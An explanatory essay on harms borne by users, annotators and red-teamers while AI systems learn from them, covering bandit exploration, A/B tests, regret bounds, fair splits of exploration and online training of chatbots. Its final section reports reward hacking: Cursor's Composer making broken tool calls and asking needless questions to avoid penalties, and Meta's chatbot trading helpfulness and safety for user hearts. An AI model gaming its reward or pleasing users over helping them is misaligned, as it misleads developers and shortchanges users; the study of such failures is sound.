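# Who bears the harms when AI models learn from live users and workers

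## What learning-time harm is

Learning-time harm is harm to a person from an interaction or task meant at least partly to produce information that improves an AI system. It can affect users when a website gives them an untried option to find out how well it works. It can also affect workers, such as annotators, who read and label violent or sexual text so that a model can learn to recognize it, and red-teamers, who get a model to produce such text so that its developers can fix the fault.

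The dilemma is older than AI. *The Belmont Report* (1979), a US national commission's statement of ethics for research on human subjects, points out that "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful" and that people may run risks while researchers find out. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), researchers first studied the mathematical learning problems known as bandits to design "ethical" medical trials, which would yield useful data while doing patients as little harm as possible. Websites now apply the same methods to their customers. In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues gave an early warning that such automated experiments were already running on a massive scale and that their particular risks had received too little attention.

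### How AI systems learn from people

A *bandit* is a learning problem in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", and sees only the result of the one it picked. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines, who can learn what a machine pays only by playing it. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a news site. Each time a reader arrives, the site shows one article and records whether the reader clicks, but it doesn't learn how the reader would have responded to a different article. The site can *exploit* by showing the article that looks best on the evidence so far, or *explore* by showing an article of uncertain appeal to learn about it. Exploring may leave that reader with a duller page. Researchers measure such losses as *regret*, the total difference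 between the results people got and the results the best option would have given them.

*Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify's Home page learns from its users. The system picks a mix of music and podcasts to suit the user, the time of day and the device, builds a page from that mix, and records whether the user plays anything from it. Usually it picks the mix with the best predicted chance of a play, but with a probability of 1.5% it draws a mix at random. The engineers found that when every mix was equally likely to be drawn, the pages often strayed too far from people's tastes, so they also tried draws clustered around each user's past habits, which worked better. The harm to any one listener is close to nothing, but if each of Spotify's roughly 600 million users opened the page once, about nine million of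 them would get a randomly drawn mix.

Spotify adopted this system in March 2025 after an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Such tests can also affect people's job prospects. In 2015 and 2019, the professional networking site LinkedIn ran tests on about 20 million people to improve the feature that suggests new contacts. Some users got more suggestions of distant acquaintances and others got fewer. Natasha Singer reported the results in The New York Times in 2022, in an article republished by the NZ Herald. A year after connecting, people who had been shown more moderately distant acquaintances were twice as likely to have landed jobs at those acquaintances' companies as people who had been shown more close ones. A LinkedIn researcher said the tests had put nobody at a disadvantage in finding work. That is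 hard to reconcile with the results, at least for users who were shown fewer of the more useful contacts.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model to raise a score, called the reward. In *online* reinforcement learning, the score comes from users' reactions, and the developer updates the model repeatedly as those reactions arrive. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant for a change, then keeps the suggested code or complains about it, and the company converts that reaction into a reward. Cursor trains its coding model Composer this way and can ship a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Chatbot users can supply a similar signal by leaving a "Love" reaction on an answer, as *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes.

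In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the signal comes from people's ratings or comparisons of a model's answers. These people are often paid workers. They are *annotators*, people who write, label, rank or correct material for training or evaluating a model. An annotator might see two replies to a question about how to ask a landlord for repairs and mark the better one. Engineers use many such comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and its predictions become the reward signal for the chatbot. Comparing replies about repairs is harmless, but the work can harm annotators when developers want the model to handle threats or sexual abuse properly, because someone has to read and judge examples of them.

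*Red-teaming* is the attempt to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the fault. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), the US military coined the term for war games in which some of its own forces played the enemy; red stood for the Soviet Union. A red-teamer might pose as a jealous ex-husband, ask a chatbot for help tracking a woman's phone, reword the request until the chatbot complies, and write up what worked. Some red-teamers do this for a living, while others volunteer, as more than 2,000 people did at the DEFCON hacking conference in 2023.

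### Three tests

The definition depends on a company's purpose, which outsiders often cannot see. Three questions about the harm itself make it easier to judge whether the definition applies.

The *knowledge test* is whether the person would have escaped the harm if the system had already known what it was trying to learn. If Spotify knew everyone's taste perfectly, it would have no reason to pick a mix at random. If a chatbot already recognized every threat, no annotator would have to label threats for it.

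The *information test* is whether the harmful event or task supplied information for improving the system. Examples of such information are the 0 that Spotify records when a listener plays nothing, an annotator's label, and a red-teamer's note of the wording that got past a chatbot's safeguards.

The *beneficiary test* asks whether the benefits go mostly to other or later people. Raghavan and colleagues treat exploration as an externality, a harmful side effect that one party imposes on another, because the algorithm would pass over the option that looks best for the current user only for the sake of future users. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) gives the phone keyboard as an example of software that adapts to a single person, suggesting words and then adjusting to what that person writes. A bad suggestion briefly delays the typist but spares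 the same typist later. It passes the knowledge test and the information test, but the person it harms also benefits, and so has much less to complain about. Spotify's listeners fall somewhere in between, since the model learns from everybody's visits, including their own.

A harm that passes all three tests is a clear case of learning-time harm. The knowledge test alone is far too broad, since most mistakes by an AI system would disappear if the system knew more. There must also be some connection between the wish to learn and what happened to the person, a distinction medicine has long made. Weisenthal (2025) notes in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* that a doctor cannot ethically prescribe a statin, a cholesterol drug, solely to see if it works outside a trial. The doctor can prescribe the statin because it seems right for this patient, watch what happens, and treat the next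 patient a little better. Doctors learn something either way, but the wish to learn helps decide what the patient gets only in a trial.

### Neighboring kinds of harm

A chatbot can give somebody dangerous advice even after its developer has stopped changing it. This is harm from a finished product, which differs from learning-time harm because nobody exposed the user to the chatbot in order to learn something. Companies make this distinction less clear when they experiment during a launch. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), an account of podcast recommendations at Spotify, describes how the company gradually increased the share of users with a new algorithm, so that the rollout served as another controlled experiment.

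Some writers would draw the boundary much more widely. Linnet Taylor, in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, regards the release of generative AI as an experiment on society as a whole. Joh (2025), in *Police Technology Experiments*, argues that police departments experiment on human subjects when they adopt unproven surveillance software, and that communities suffer unjustified stops and arrests as a result. Both describe real exposure to untested technology. But Joh also complains that some of these programs had no clear hypothesis and little evaluation, so hardly anyone learned anything from them, and they fail the information test. *The Belmont Report* likewise says that a medical procedure does not count as research merely because it is "experimental" in the sense of new or untested. The narrower usage is worth keeping because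 the two problems need opposite remedies, since an unevaluated police tool calls for more of the testing that causes learning-time harm.

People would not necessarily be better off without the test. Michelle Meyer, writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015), describes an "A/B illusion" in which people see risk and unequal power in an experiment, but overlook both when somebody powerful imposes an untested innovation on everyone. She argues that it is sometimes more ethical to compare A with B, even without consent, than to follow a hunch and give everybody A. The knowledge test is ambiguous in such cases. A user who keeps the old version during an A/B test may miss out on a better one. That user would have had the better version if the company had known which was better, but would have had the old version anyway if there had been no test. The definition does not specify which comparison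 to use, so it is unclear whether such users count as harmed.

People whose writing or pictures a company copied for training may also have a grievance over privacy, credit or lost income. Their injury comes from the use of something they made for their own reasons, not from an interaction or task that hurt them while the system learned from it.

Ordinary workplace strain is harder to separate from learning-time harm. Annotators and red-teamers can have low pay, tight quotas and bad managers, like workers in any other job. One way to isolate the learning-time part is to imagine the same shift and quota with photographs of furniture in place of descriptions of child abuse. Any strain that would remain is ordinary. The separation is never perfect, because the quota also determines how many of those descriptions a person has to read in a day.

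### Four hard cases

Suppose a chatbot that no longer changes gives a user advice that makes her ill, and six months later the developer adds her conversation to the training data for the next version. This looks like harm by a finished product, because the wish to learn had no influence on the advice she received, even though her conversation later supplied information that will benefit others. She is like a patient whose doctor prescribed in good faith and later drew a lesson from the result. The case is less clear if the developer trains on users' conversations as a matter of policy, because gathering information is then part of the reason for running the service, and the words "at least in part" in the definition seem to cover her. A useful test is whether she would have received the same answer from a company with no interest in learning from her. If the developer released a half-tested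 version early to collect conversations, she would not have, and the harm counts as learning-time harm. If the company would have released the same model on the same day regardless, the definition gives no clear answer.

Suppose a content moderator's decisions about which posts stay up on a platform also train a classifier, a program that sorts posts automatically, and one of the posts is a video of a killing. Her distress meets every condition of the definition: a better classifier would have spared her the video, her decision improves the classifier, and the benefit goes to later viewers and moderators. But it would be odd to attribute all of the distress to learning, because the platform needed somebody to take the video down that afternoon anyway. Distress from old posts that the platform sends her only to obtain more labels clearly counts as learning-time harm. The definition doesn't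 specify how to divide an hour of work that serves both purposes. Matias and Wright add the complication that governments sometimes require companies to remove records of harmful behavior before algorithms can learn from them. A moderator who does that work improves the system by keeping material away from it. *The Belmont Report* addressed a similar mixture in medicine, where doctors may evaluate a therapy while giving it, and adopted the inclusive rule that an activity should undergo review if it contains any element of research.

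The definition can cover a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car, even though he is neither a user nor a worker and agreed to nothing. The test drive was a task for producing information, and the harm need only fall on "a person". But the cause of the crash matters. If the software had not yet learned to recognize someone in a wheelchair, the case passes all three tests. If a brake line burst, better-trained software might not have saved him, so the case probably fails the knowledge test. Once the company starts selling rides while still recording every trip, the pedestrian's case raises the same doubt as that of the chatbot user who fell ill.

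Learning-time harm can also happen to a red-teamer who works on a model already on sale, because the definition depends on the purpose of the task, not its date. Gillespie and colleagues point out that developers continue to evaluate models during use, and provoking a chatbot is no easier on the person in the month after its release than in the month before. Red-teaming done for show is a harder case. Critics whom Gillespie and colleagues cite worry that red-teaming can be "security theater". If a company commissions the work purely to reassure its customers and never means to act on the findings, the work isn't meant to improve the system. The red-teamer then falls outside the definition even though she reads the same vile output, which looks like a real weakness in the definition.

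### What each group stands to gain and lose

In the 19th and early 20th centuries, poor ward patients bore most of the burden of medical research, while the improved care went mainly to private patients. *The Belmont Report* treats this as a question of justice. The same question arises for red-teamers, annotators and users, although each group gets something different in return.

Staff red-teamers get a salary and some job security, though Gillespie and colleagues doubt that they can always refuse an assignment. Outside experts may receive free use of the model, job opportunities or bragging rights instead of money. The particular risk of the work is that red-teamers help create the harmful material. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who adopts the outlook and coded language of white supremacists to see whether a model will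 write racist content. They warn of *moral injury*, lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong.

Annotators are paid to judge material produced by other people or by a model. When the material is violent or sexual, seeing a great deal of it may harm them. Sometimes the same workers also prompt the model to produce the material they judge. In early work, the AI company Anthropic instructed several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and then had them assess its answers for harm.

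Users benefit from a service that improves by learning from earlier users. They usually lose very little, perhaps seeing a dull page or a clumsy answer, but a test can also make someone miss a job lead or receive a wrongful penalty. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning against abuse on a social network, acknowledges that its experiments might punish innocent people. It therefore included only users whom its classifiers marked as abusive with high confidence. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time, so nearly one in ten of the included users could still have been innocent. Users are also the group least likely to know that they are taking part. Companies carry out most of their learning activities without asking for consent to the particular study, according to *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers*.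 When the results of the LinkedIn tests came out, the company's privacy policy did not explicitly tell members that it might run tests on them.

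## What exploration costs and which users pay

When a system tries an uncertain option on someone, that person usually loses very little. Bandit theory provides a way to calculate the smallest total loss users must bear before the system has learned what it needs to know, and how that loss divides between groups of users. The division that minimizes the total loss can be very unequal.

### The least that learning can cost

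The formula for regret multiplies each option's shortfall by the number of people who receive it. Suppose T people use a system one after another. Write Δⱼ for the gap between the average reward of option j and that of the best option, and Nⱼ for the number of people who get option j. The regret is

R(T) = Σⱼ Δⱼ × E[Nⱼ]

where Σ adds up the options and E[Nⱼ] is the expected value of Nⱼ, its average over the luck of the draw. If 100 readers of a news site get an article whose chance of a click is 0.02 lower than the best article's, the regret is two clicks. Readers who get the best article add nothing. Regret therefore makes the same comparison as the knowledge test, with a system that already knew the answer.

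Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how low regret can go. Their result applies to any rule that performs well whatever the true rewards happen to be. More exactly, the rule's regret must grow more slowly than any power of T, even T to the power 0.01, in every possible case. This condition excludes a stubborn rule that always picks option 1, which has no regret if option 1 is the best but loses something on every single person if it isn't. For a rule that meets the condition, when T is large, regret is at least about

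(Σⱼ Δⱼ / Iⱼ) × ln T

where the sum covers only the inferior options and ln is the natural logarithm. Iⱼ, the Kullback-Leibler number, measures how much evidence a single try of option j gives, on average, for telling it apart from an option as good as the best one. If rewards follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, Iⱼ equals Δⱼ²/2, and the system has to try option j on about (2/Δⱼ²) × ln T people.

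No reliably good learner can avoid this, because it cannot distinguish a bad option from a good one with unlucky results without trying it more often. Suppose option 2 is worse than option 1 by 0.5, and the system stops trying option 2 after n attempts. Suppose also that there is a second world where option 1 is the same but option 2 is slightly better. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (2016) describes this kind of proof as a comparison with alternative rewards that are "not too far" from the real ones but should lead to very different behavior. In the second world, the n results from option 2 could by chance look like the poor results from the first, with a probability of roughly e to the power −n/8. The system would then give almost everybody the worse option, and its losses would be proportional to T. To keep the expected loss small, the system must reduce the probability of this mistake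 to about 1/T, which requires n to be at least 8 ln T.

For a million people, 8 ln T is about 111, so about that many get the worse option. Each loses 0.5 on average, for a total regret of about 55. Lai and Robbins also constructed a rule that achieves this level of regret in the long run. It tries an apparently inferior option again whenever an optimistic estimate of its reward, called an upper confidence bound, is at least as high as the current leader's average. Their regret bound strictly applies only in the limit as T grows, but *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives a guarantee for finite numbers of people with the same leading constant, so 55 is a reasonable guide.

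Under this formula, the closer two options are, the more people it takes to tell them apart. With a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.5, about 2,800 people in a million get the worse option, and although each loses only a fifth as much, total regret rises to about 276. With a gap of 1, only 28 people get the worse option. This is somewhat reassuring, because fewer people get an option the worse it is on average.

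The users who get the worse option are concentrated early, because their number grows logarithmically, and so more and more slowly. With the gap of 0.5, about half of the 111 are among the first thousand users, and the rest are spread over the remaining 999,000. An early user has roughly a 1 in 18 chance of getting the worse option, compared with roughly 1 in 18,000 for a later one. These odds are rough because a thousand users is far from the limit in which the formula holds, but the imbalance between early and late users is real.

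### Why the worst-off group does the exploring

The bound gives the number of people who must try a bad option but doesn't identify which people. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, studied what happens when users belong to groups with different options, as when a doctor can't give a certain drug to patients with kidney disease. In their simplest example, group A can use options 1 and 2, and group B can use options 1 and 3. The average rewards are 0 for option 1, 0.5 for option 2 and 0.7 for option 3, again with a variance of 1, and each new user is equally likely to come from either group. Option 1 is a poor choice for both groups, but the system can learn that only by having some users try it.

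If the groups learned separately, group A would face the case worked out above. Its members would try option 1 about 8 ln T times and lose 0.5 each time, for a regret of 4 ln T. Group B's gap is 0.7, so its members would need only (2/0.49) ln T, or about 4.08 ln T, tries. They would lose 0.7 each time, for a regret of about 2.86 ln T. Group B needs fewer tries because its larger gap is easier to detect.

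If the groups share their data, 8 ln T tries of option 1 are enough for both together, because a result is equally informative whoever received it. That many tries settle the harder question of whether option 1 could beat 0.5, which also settles group B's question. Each try adds 0.5 to total regret if a member of group A makes it and 0.7 if a member of group B does, so total regret is lowest when group A makes all of them. It then falls from 6.86 ln T to 4 ln T. Group B gets the entire reduction, with its regret falling to almost nothing, while group A's regret stays at 4 ln T, the same as without sharing.

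Baek and Farias prove that if one group's best option is worse than every other group's, that group gains nothing from sharing data under any policy that minimizes total regret. Its members lose less by trying a bad option, so a policy that considers only total losses will favor experimenting on them.

A standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm behaves this way without anyone designing it to. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's average result and picks the option with the highest total. An option's margin grows slowly over time and shrinks each time the option is tried. As soon as the total for option 1 rises above 0.5, the next member of group A gets option 1 and the margin shrinks again. So the total almost never reaches 0.7, where a member of group B would get option 1. When Baek and Farias simulated this algorithm, group B's regret stayed almost flat after about 200 users.

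The groups compete like this only over options that are bad for every group able to use them. If option 1 were better than option 2 but worse than option 3, members of group A would choose it for their own benefit, and group B would learn about it without harm to anyone.

Even when there is a conflict, it is debatable whether group A has been wronged. It is no worse off than it would have been alone, and group B's benefit takes nothing from it. But its members can complain that they supply all the data and get none of the gain. The claim that sharing does group A no harm also depends on taking a long-run view. Baek and Farias discuss an example from Raghavan and colleagues in which a minority does worse because a majority is present. Two options are so nearly equal that, for a long time, the algorithm mostly picks whichever has been tried less. The majority can use only one option and tries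 it constantly, so the algorithm steers minority members who have a choice toward the other, even if it is slightly worse. This harm becomes negligible as T goes to infinity, but real users may meet the system long before the harm is negligible.

### A fairer split and its price

To find a fair division, Baek and Farias used the mathematician John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, which starts from what each party would get alone and picks the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. Nash showed that only this solution meets four conditions: no other agreement could help one party without hurting another, parties in identical positions get identical gains, changing the units in which one party measures its gains doesn't affect the choice, and removing an agreement that nobody would have picked doesn't affect it either. The least-regret policy does as badly as possible by this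 standard, because group A gains nothing and the product is therefore zero.

The split for the example takes only a few lines to derive. Let x be group B's share of the 8 ln T tries, and leave out the factor ln T, which multiplies everything. Group A avoids 8x tries that would have cost it 0.5 each, so it gains 4x. Group B avoids the 2.86 it would have lost alone but now makes 8x tries at 0.7 each, so it gains 2.86 − 5.6x. The product of the gains is

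4x × (2.86 − 5.6x)

which is zero when x is 0 and again when x is about 0.51, and is highest halfway between them. Group B therefore does about 25.5% of the exploring and group A about 74.5%. Group A's regret falls from 4 to 2.98, group B's rises from 0 to 1.43, and the total comes to 4.41, about 10% above the minimum. In a system with a million users, group B would make about 28 of the 111 tries.

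*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) instead aims to minimize the highest regret of any group when splitting exploration. In the example, both groups would have equal regret, and group B would do about 42% of the exploring.

| Policy | Group A's regret (× ln T) | Group B's regret (× ln T) | Total (× ln T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
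| Least total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash split | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |
| Equal regret | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

If group B did all the exploring, its regret would be 5.6 ln T, nearly twice what it would have alone, and it would be better off keeping its data to itself. The argument for this would be that even after a few bad tries, group B's members do better on average than group A's. Baek and Farias treat the fact that group B has a better option as a separate fairness problem. That inequality would remain even if every reward were already known, so it fails the knowledge test and is not a learning-time harm.

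The calculated difference of 10% is a long-run figure. Baek and Farias also simulated the example 500 times with 3,000 users and compared the standard algorithm with one that follows the Nash split. The fair algorithm updates its estimates of the rewards and each group's share of the exploration as it runs. It gives a user an option that needs exploring only if that user's group has not yet completed its share. Its total regret was 4.7% higher than the standard algorithm's. The difference is probably smaller because the standard algorithm also makes some members of group B try option 1 in the early period.

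Fairness can reduce the saving from shared data, and the size of the loss depends heavily on which groups share which options. Baek and Farias generated random examples and measured how much of the saving the Nash split gives up. When each group had a random half of the options on average, the median loss was 7% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. In a deliberately lopsided arrangement, where one group could use every option and each of the others only two, the median loss rose from 33% with three groups to 52% with fifty. A company therefore can't assume that the loss will be small without checking its own case.

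Groups also need options in common to benefit from pooling their data. Blanchard and Goyal consider groups that each choose one option per round. If every group can use every option, the worst-case regret per group is divided by the square root of the number of groups, so a hundred groups learning together could each have about a tenth of the regret they would have alone.

### The warfarin study

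Baek and Farias also applied their method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients. They used the records of 5,700 patients, collected by 21 research groups in nine countries. The records gave the dose that doctors had eventually found for each patient by trial and error. Baek and Farias sorted these doses into low, medium and high and modeled a system that picks a category based on a few traits, such as age, weight and certain genetic variants. The reward depended on whether the system picked the right category.

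They then calculated the long-run regret of three racial groups, labeled A, B and C (unrelated to the groups in the example above). The figures are multiples of ln T, so how they compare matters more than their size.

| Racial group | Regret if learning alone | Regret under least-total policy | Regret under Nash split | Gain under least-total policy | Gain under Nash split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
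| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 | 69.2 | 49.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 | 7.6 | 24.6 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 | 100.4 | 99.6 |

Under the least-total policy, group C bears 90% of the regret and gains only 7.6 from sharing data, while group B gains 69.2. The Nash split more than triples group C's gain, to 24.6, and reduces the total gain by just 0.8%. Only group B loses from the change, and group C still bears about two-thirds of the regret. (The paper's discussion names group B as the one that benefits, but its results table shows that it is group C.)

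Baek and Farias calculated these results from past patient records, and no patient received a dose because of the study. They fitted a model to all the records, treated that model as correct, and solved for the shares that each policy would settle into. They did not simulate the system learning from one patient after another. The study is good evidence that a severe imbalance can arise from realistic medical data, and that it can in principle be corrected with few extra wrong doses. It doesn't show how many extra patients would get a wrong dose in a real clinic, where the system would have to learn from a limited number of people and the model might be wrong.

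### Free riders and latecomers

Group B in the two-group example learns that option 1 is bad without trying it. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) studies individuals who can do the same by watching others, such as diners who read restaurant reviews. A diner who relies only on her own experience has to keep trying doubtful restaurants, and her regret grows with the logarithm of the number of meals. If another diner with the same tastes can read her reviews, he can keep his regret below a fixed amount, however many meals he eats.

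Often he doesn't even need the reviews and can go to the restaurant she has visited most. This works if she is very unlikely to have a large number of bad meals. Jung and colleagues show that it can fail even when her average regret is low. In their example, the diner occasionally gives up and spends a long stretch at the restaurant that has looked worst so far. Anyone who copies her choices without knowing how the meals turned out will follow her there.

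Free riding is harder when people have different tastes. Suppose the first diner hated a restaurant. Perhaps she dislikes noise and it was noisy, or she likes a crowd and it was quiet. Someone who doesn't know her tastes can learn nothing from her reaction. Jung and colleagues prove that in such cases a free rider may need to know both other people's characteristics and their results, and that if he lacks either, his regret can again grow logarithmically. A diner will rarely have both kinds of information, but a company that runs a recommendation system often does, and it can pass the benefit on to later users without their having to do anything.

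Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025), in *Envious Explore and Exploit*, measured the resulting inequality between early and late users. In their model, the same people use a system repeatedly, as drivers use a navigation app. The quality of each option varies between rounds but stays the same within a round, roughly as traffic on a road might stay the same for an hour. The system can therefore learn from the first driver of the morning and use the result to advise the second.

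In their worked example, each of two options has a reward that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The first user gets option 1 and receives 1/2 on average. If the result is at least 1/2, the second user also gets option 1 and receives 3/4 on average. Otherwise, the second user gets the untried option 2 and receives 1/2 on average. Each case happens half the time, so the second user averages 5/8, which is 1/8 more per round than the first user.

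Ben-Porat and colleagues define envy as the largest difference between any two users' total rewards. It depends mainly on who comes first. If the same person always comes first, the difference grows in proportion to the number of rounds and averages about 46 after a year of daily use. If the order is random each day, neither person has an advantage on average, but luck doesn't fully cancel out, so the difference still grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. After a year it would typically be between 5 and 6. The difference stops growing with time if the system can nudge users who are ahead to come earlier, for example by sending a notification.

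A system can also limit envy by not using some of what it learns. In the same two-person example, Ben-Porat and colleagues designed a rule that gives the second user option 2 only when doing so could not push the difference above 1. The rule keeps at least half of the benefit the system would otherwise get from learning. The second user bears the loss of the rest, because they get a known poor option instead of a possibly better one. That seems hard to justify when the first user gains only less reason for envy.

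These remedies work for people who come back. In many clinical trials, each person takes part only once, so an early participant has no later round in which to catch up. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, point out that an algorithm can have the best possible average regret in the long run even if a sizeable share of its first users could expect no reward. They study measures that give more weight to the people with the worst prospects. Suppose four users have expected rewards of 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The ordinary average is 0.55. The harmonic mean, 4 / (1/0.1 + 1/0.7 + 1/0.7 + 1/0.7), is 0.28. A stricter version, which squares each reward before inverting it and takes a square root at the end, gives 0.19.

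Protecting early users by such a measure can substantially increase regret. With k options and T people, the smallest worst-case regret per person under the ordinary average is roughly proportional to the square root of k/T. Sarkar and colleagues prove that under the squared measure it is proportional to the square root of k²/T, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 options, that is about ten times as much. The harmonic mean causes no comparable increase, so moderate protection for early users adds far less regret than strict protection.

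### What regret leaves out

All these calculations start from regret or a similar total, which is poorly suited to measuring rare, serious harm. Regret is the same whether a thousand people each lose 0.01 or one person loses 10. Suppose a new option gives nearly every user 0.01 more than the old one, but one user in 10,000 loses 50. Its average reward is still about 0.005 higher. A system that minimizes regret would therefore count the new option as the best one and record a small regret each time it gave a user the old one.

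Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, trace the problem to the assumption, behind most algorithms with regret guarantees, that the system can recover from any mistake. Such algorithms essentially try everything, which is dangerous if some mistakes are irreparable. Plaut and colleagues instead treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and multiply the payoffs together. A hundred rounds that are each 99% safe have an average payoff of 0.99, but the chance of getting through all of them is only 37%. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor what to do or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, though under some conditions it can ask less and less often. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), notes that some definitions of regret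 allow catastrophic errors as long as the system does as well as possible afterward. Such definitions may be a sensible way to judge the system's later decisions, but they leave out the harm to whoever suffered the error.

The stricter fairness measures don't solve this problem either. Sarkar and colleagues judge each person's prospects before chance decides what that person gets, so two patients with the same odds count as equal even if one recovers and the other dies. They also assume that no option has a negative average reward, as when doctors have already screened the treatments for safety. They acknowledge that a treatment that helps on average can still have harmful side effects in some cases.

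Regret also measures only what the reward records. In the warfarin study, medium and high doses count as equally wrong for a patient who needs a low dose, although the high dose is presumably more likely to cause dangerous bleeding. A dose that is too low, which can leave a patient exposed to clots, also counts the same. Group C's gain of 24.6 therefore means fewer wrong dose categories, but not necessarily fewer injuries. The stakes are usually lower for a news site that records only clicks, but the reward can differ much more from what is good for the user when the user is confiding in a chatbot.

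A split is fair only between groups that somebody has defined in advance. Baek and Farias's algorithms work only if each new user's group is known, and they do nothing about unequal burdens within a group. The choice of groups also changes who bears the burden. When Baek and Farias divided the same warfarin patients by age instead of race, the Nash split raised the gain of patients under 70 from 13.1 to 15.4 and lowered that of older patients from 54.9 to 48.7. A 75-year-old patient in racial group C would therefore do more of the exploring under one division than under the other, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

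Acting on the labels is also awkward because, as Baek and Farias note, patients of different races could match on all the medical traits their system used. To carry out the Nash split, the system would have to give some of these patients different chances of an exploratory dose because of their race. A hospital might well find that harder to defend than the imbalance the split was meant to correct.

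## Chatbots and coding assistants trained on their users' reactions

A chatbot trained on its users' reactions changes in response to them, so earlier users help shape the version that later users get. By contrast, when a news site shows a reader an article to find out whether it appeals, the article stays the same however the reader responds. Training on reactions can harm some users by giving them a worse version while the company finds out how good it is. It can harm others by giving them a version that has learned to please people rather than help them, because a thumbs-up shows only that somebody liked an answer.

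### How a reaction becomes a new model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes one form of the loop at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a reply and pick a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. Meta's engineers collected a million past replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a second model to predict whether a reply would get one. The chatbot then wrote four answers to each of many prompts, and training made it more likely to produce answers like those that scored highest. The scoring combined the second model's predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' judgments. The engineers then gave the new version to randomly chosen users and counted the hearts, which could become training data.

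Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, in a cycle that takes only about five hours. It first collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, from programmers' sessions with the current version. Cursor then turns the programmers' responses into rewards, uses them to adjust the model, runs automated tests on the result and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Jackson and colleagues explain that, because the cycle is so short, the feedback comes from almost the same version that they are about to adjust. Feedback on an older version would be more likely to reinforce a habit beyond the point where it helps.

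In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in programmers' code 2.28% more often, programmers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but the first two measures are fairly close to what a programmer wants.

The model also learned two bad habits in production. One involved the tool calls Composer often has to make to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid call. Suppose a success earned 1 point, a failure lost 1 point, and the model had a 30% chance of success on a hard task. A valid attempt would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, while a broken tool call would lose nothing. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until the engineers began counting them as failures.

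The other habit was asking needless questions. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer to clarify. Asking is sometimes the right thing to do, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. The engineers noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward.

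A programmer who ran into either habit lost some time, though probably not much. This was still a clear learning-time harm, because the engineers learned from the faulty sessions what to fix for later users.

### Why approval can rise while welfare falls

Users find out fairly quickly when code doesn't work, because it causes trouble. Advice about a marriage or a medical worry may take months to go wrong, long after the user has rated it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists users' shortsightedness among several reasons why feedback can reward harm. People also like to hear that they are right, they can't see everything a chatbot does on their behalf, and a few may reward bad behavior on purpose.

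Meta measured part of the trade-off in a live test that compared a baseline chatbot with two versions that gave more weight to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The milder version got 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. Safety also tended to fall as hearts rose, partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one.

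Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to only 280 more per million replies. The same version used the word "bye" in 2.8% of replies instead of 0.72%, or about 21,000 more per million. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in some cases it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who had typed gibberish. This fault was easy to see, but the increase in hearts is harder to judge for role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where it was largest. Those users may have received more comfort or just more agreement, and a count of hearts can't distinguish the two.

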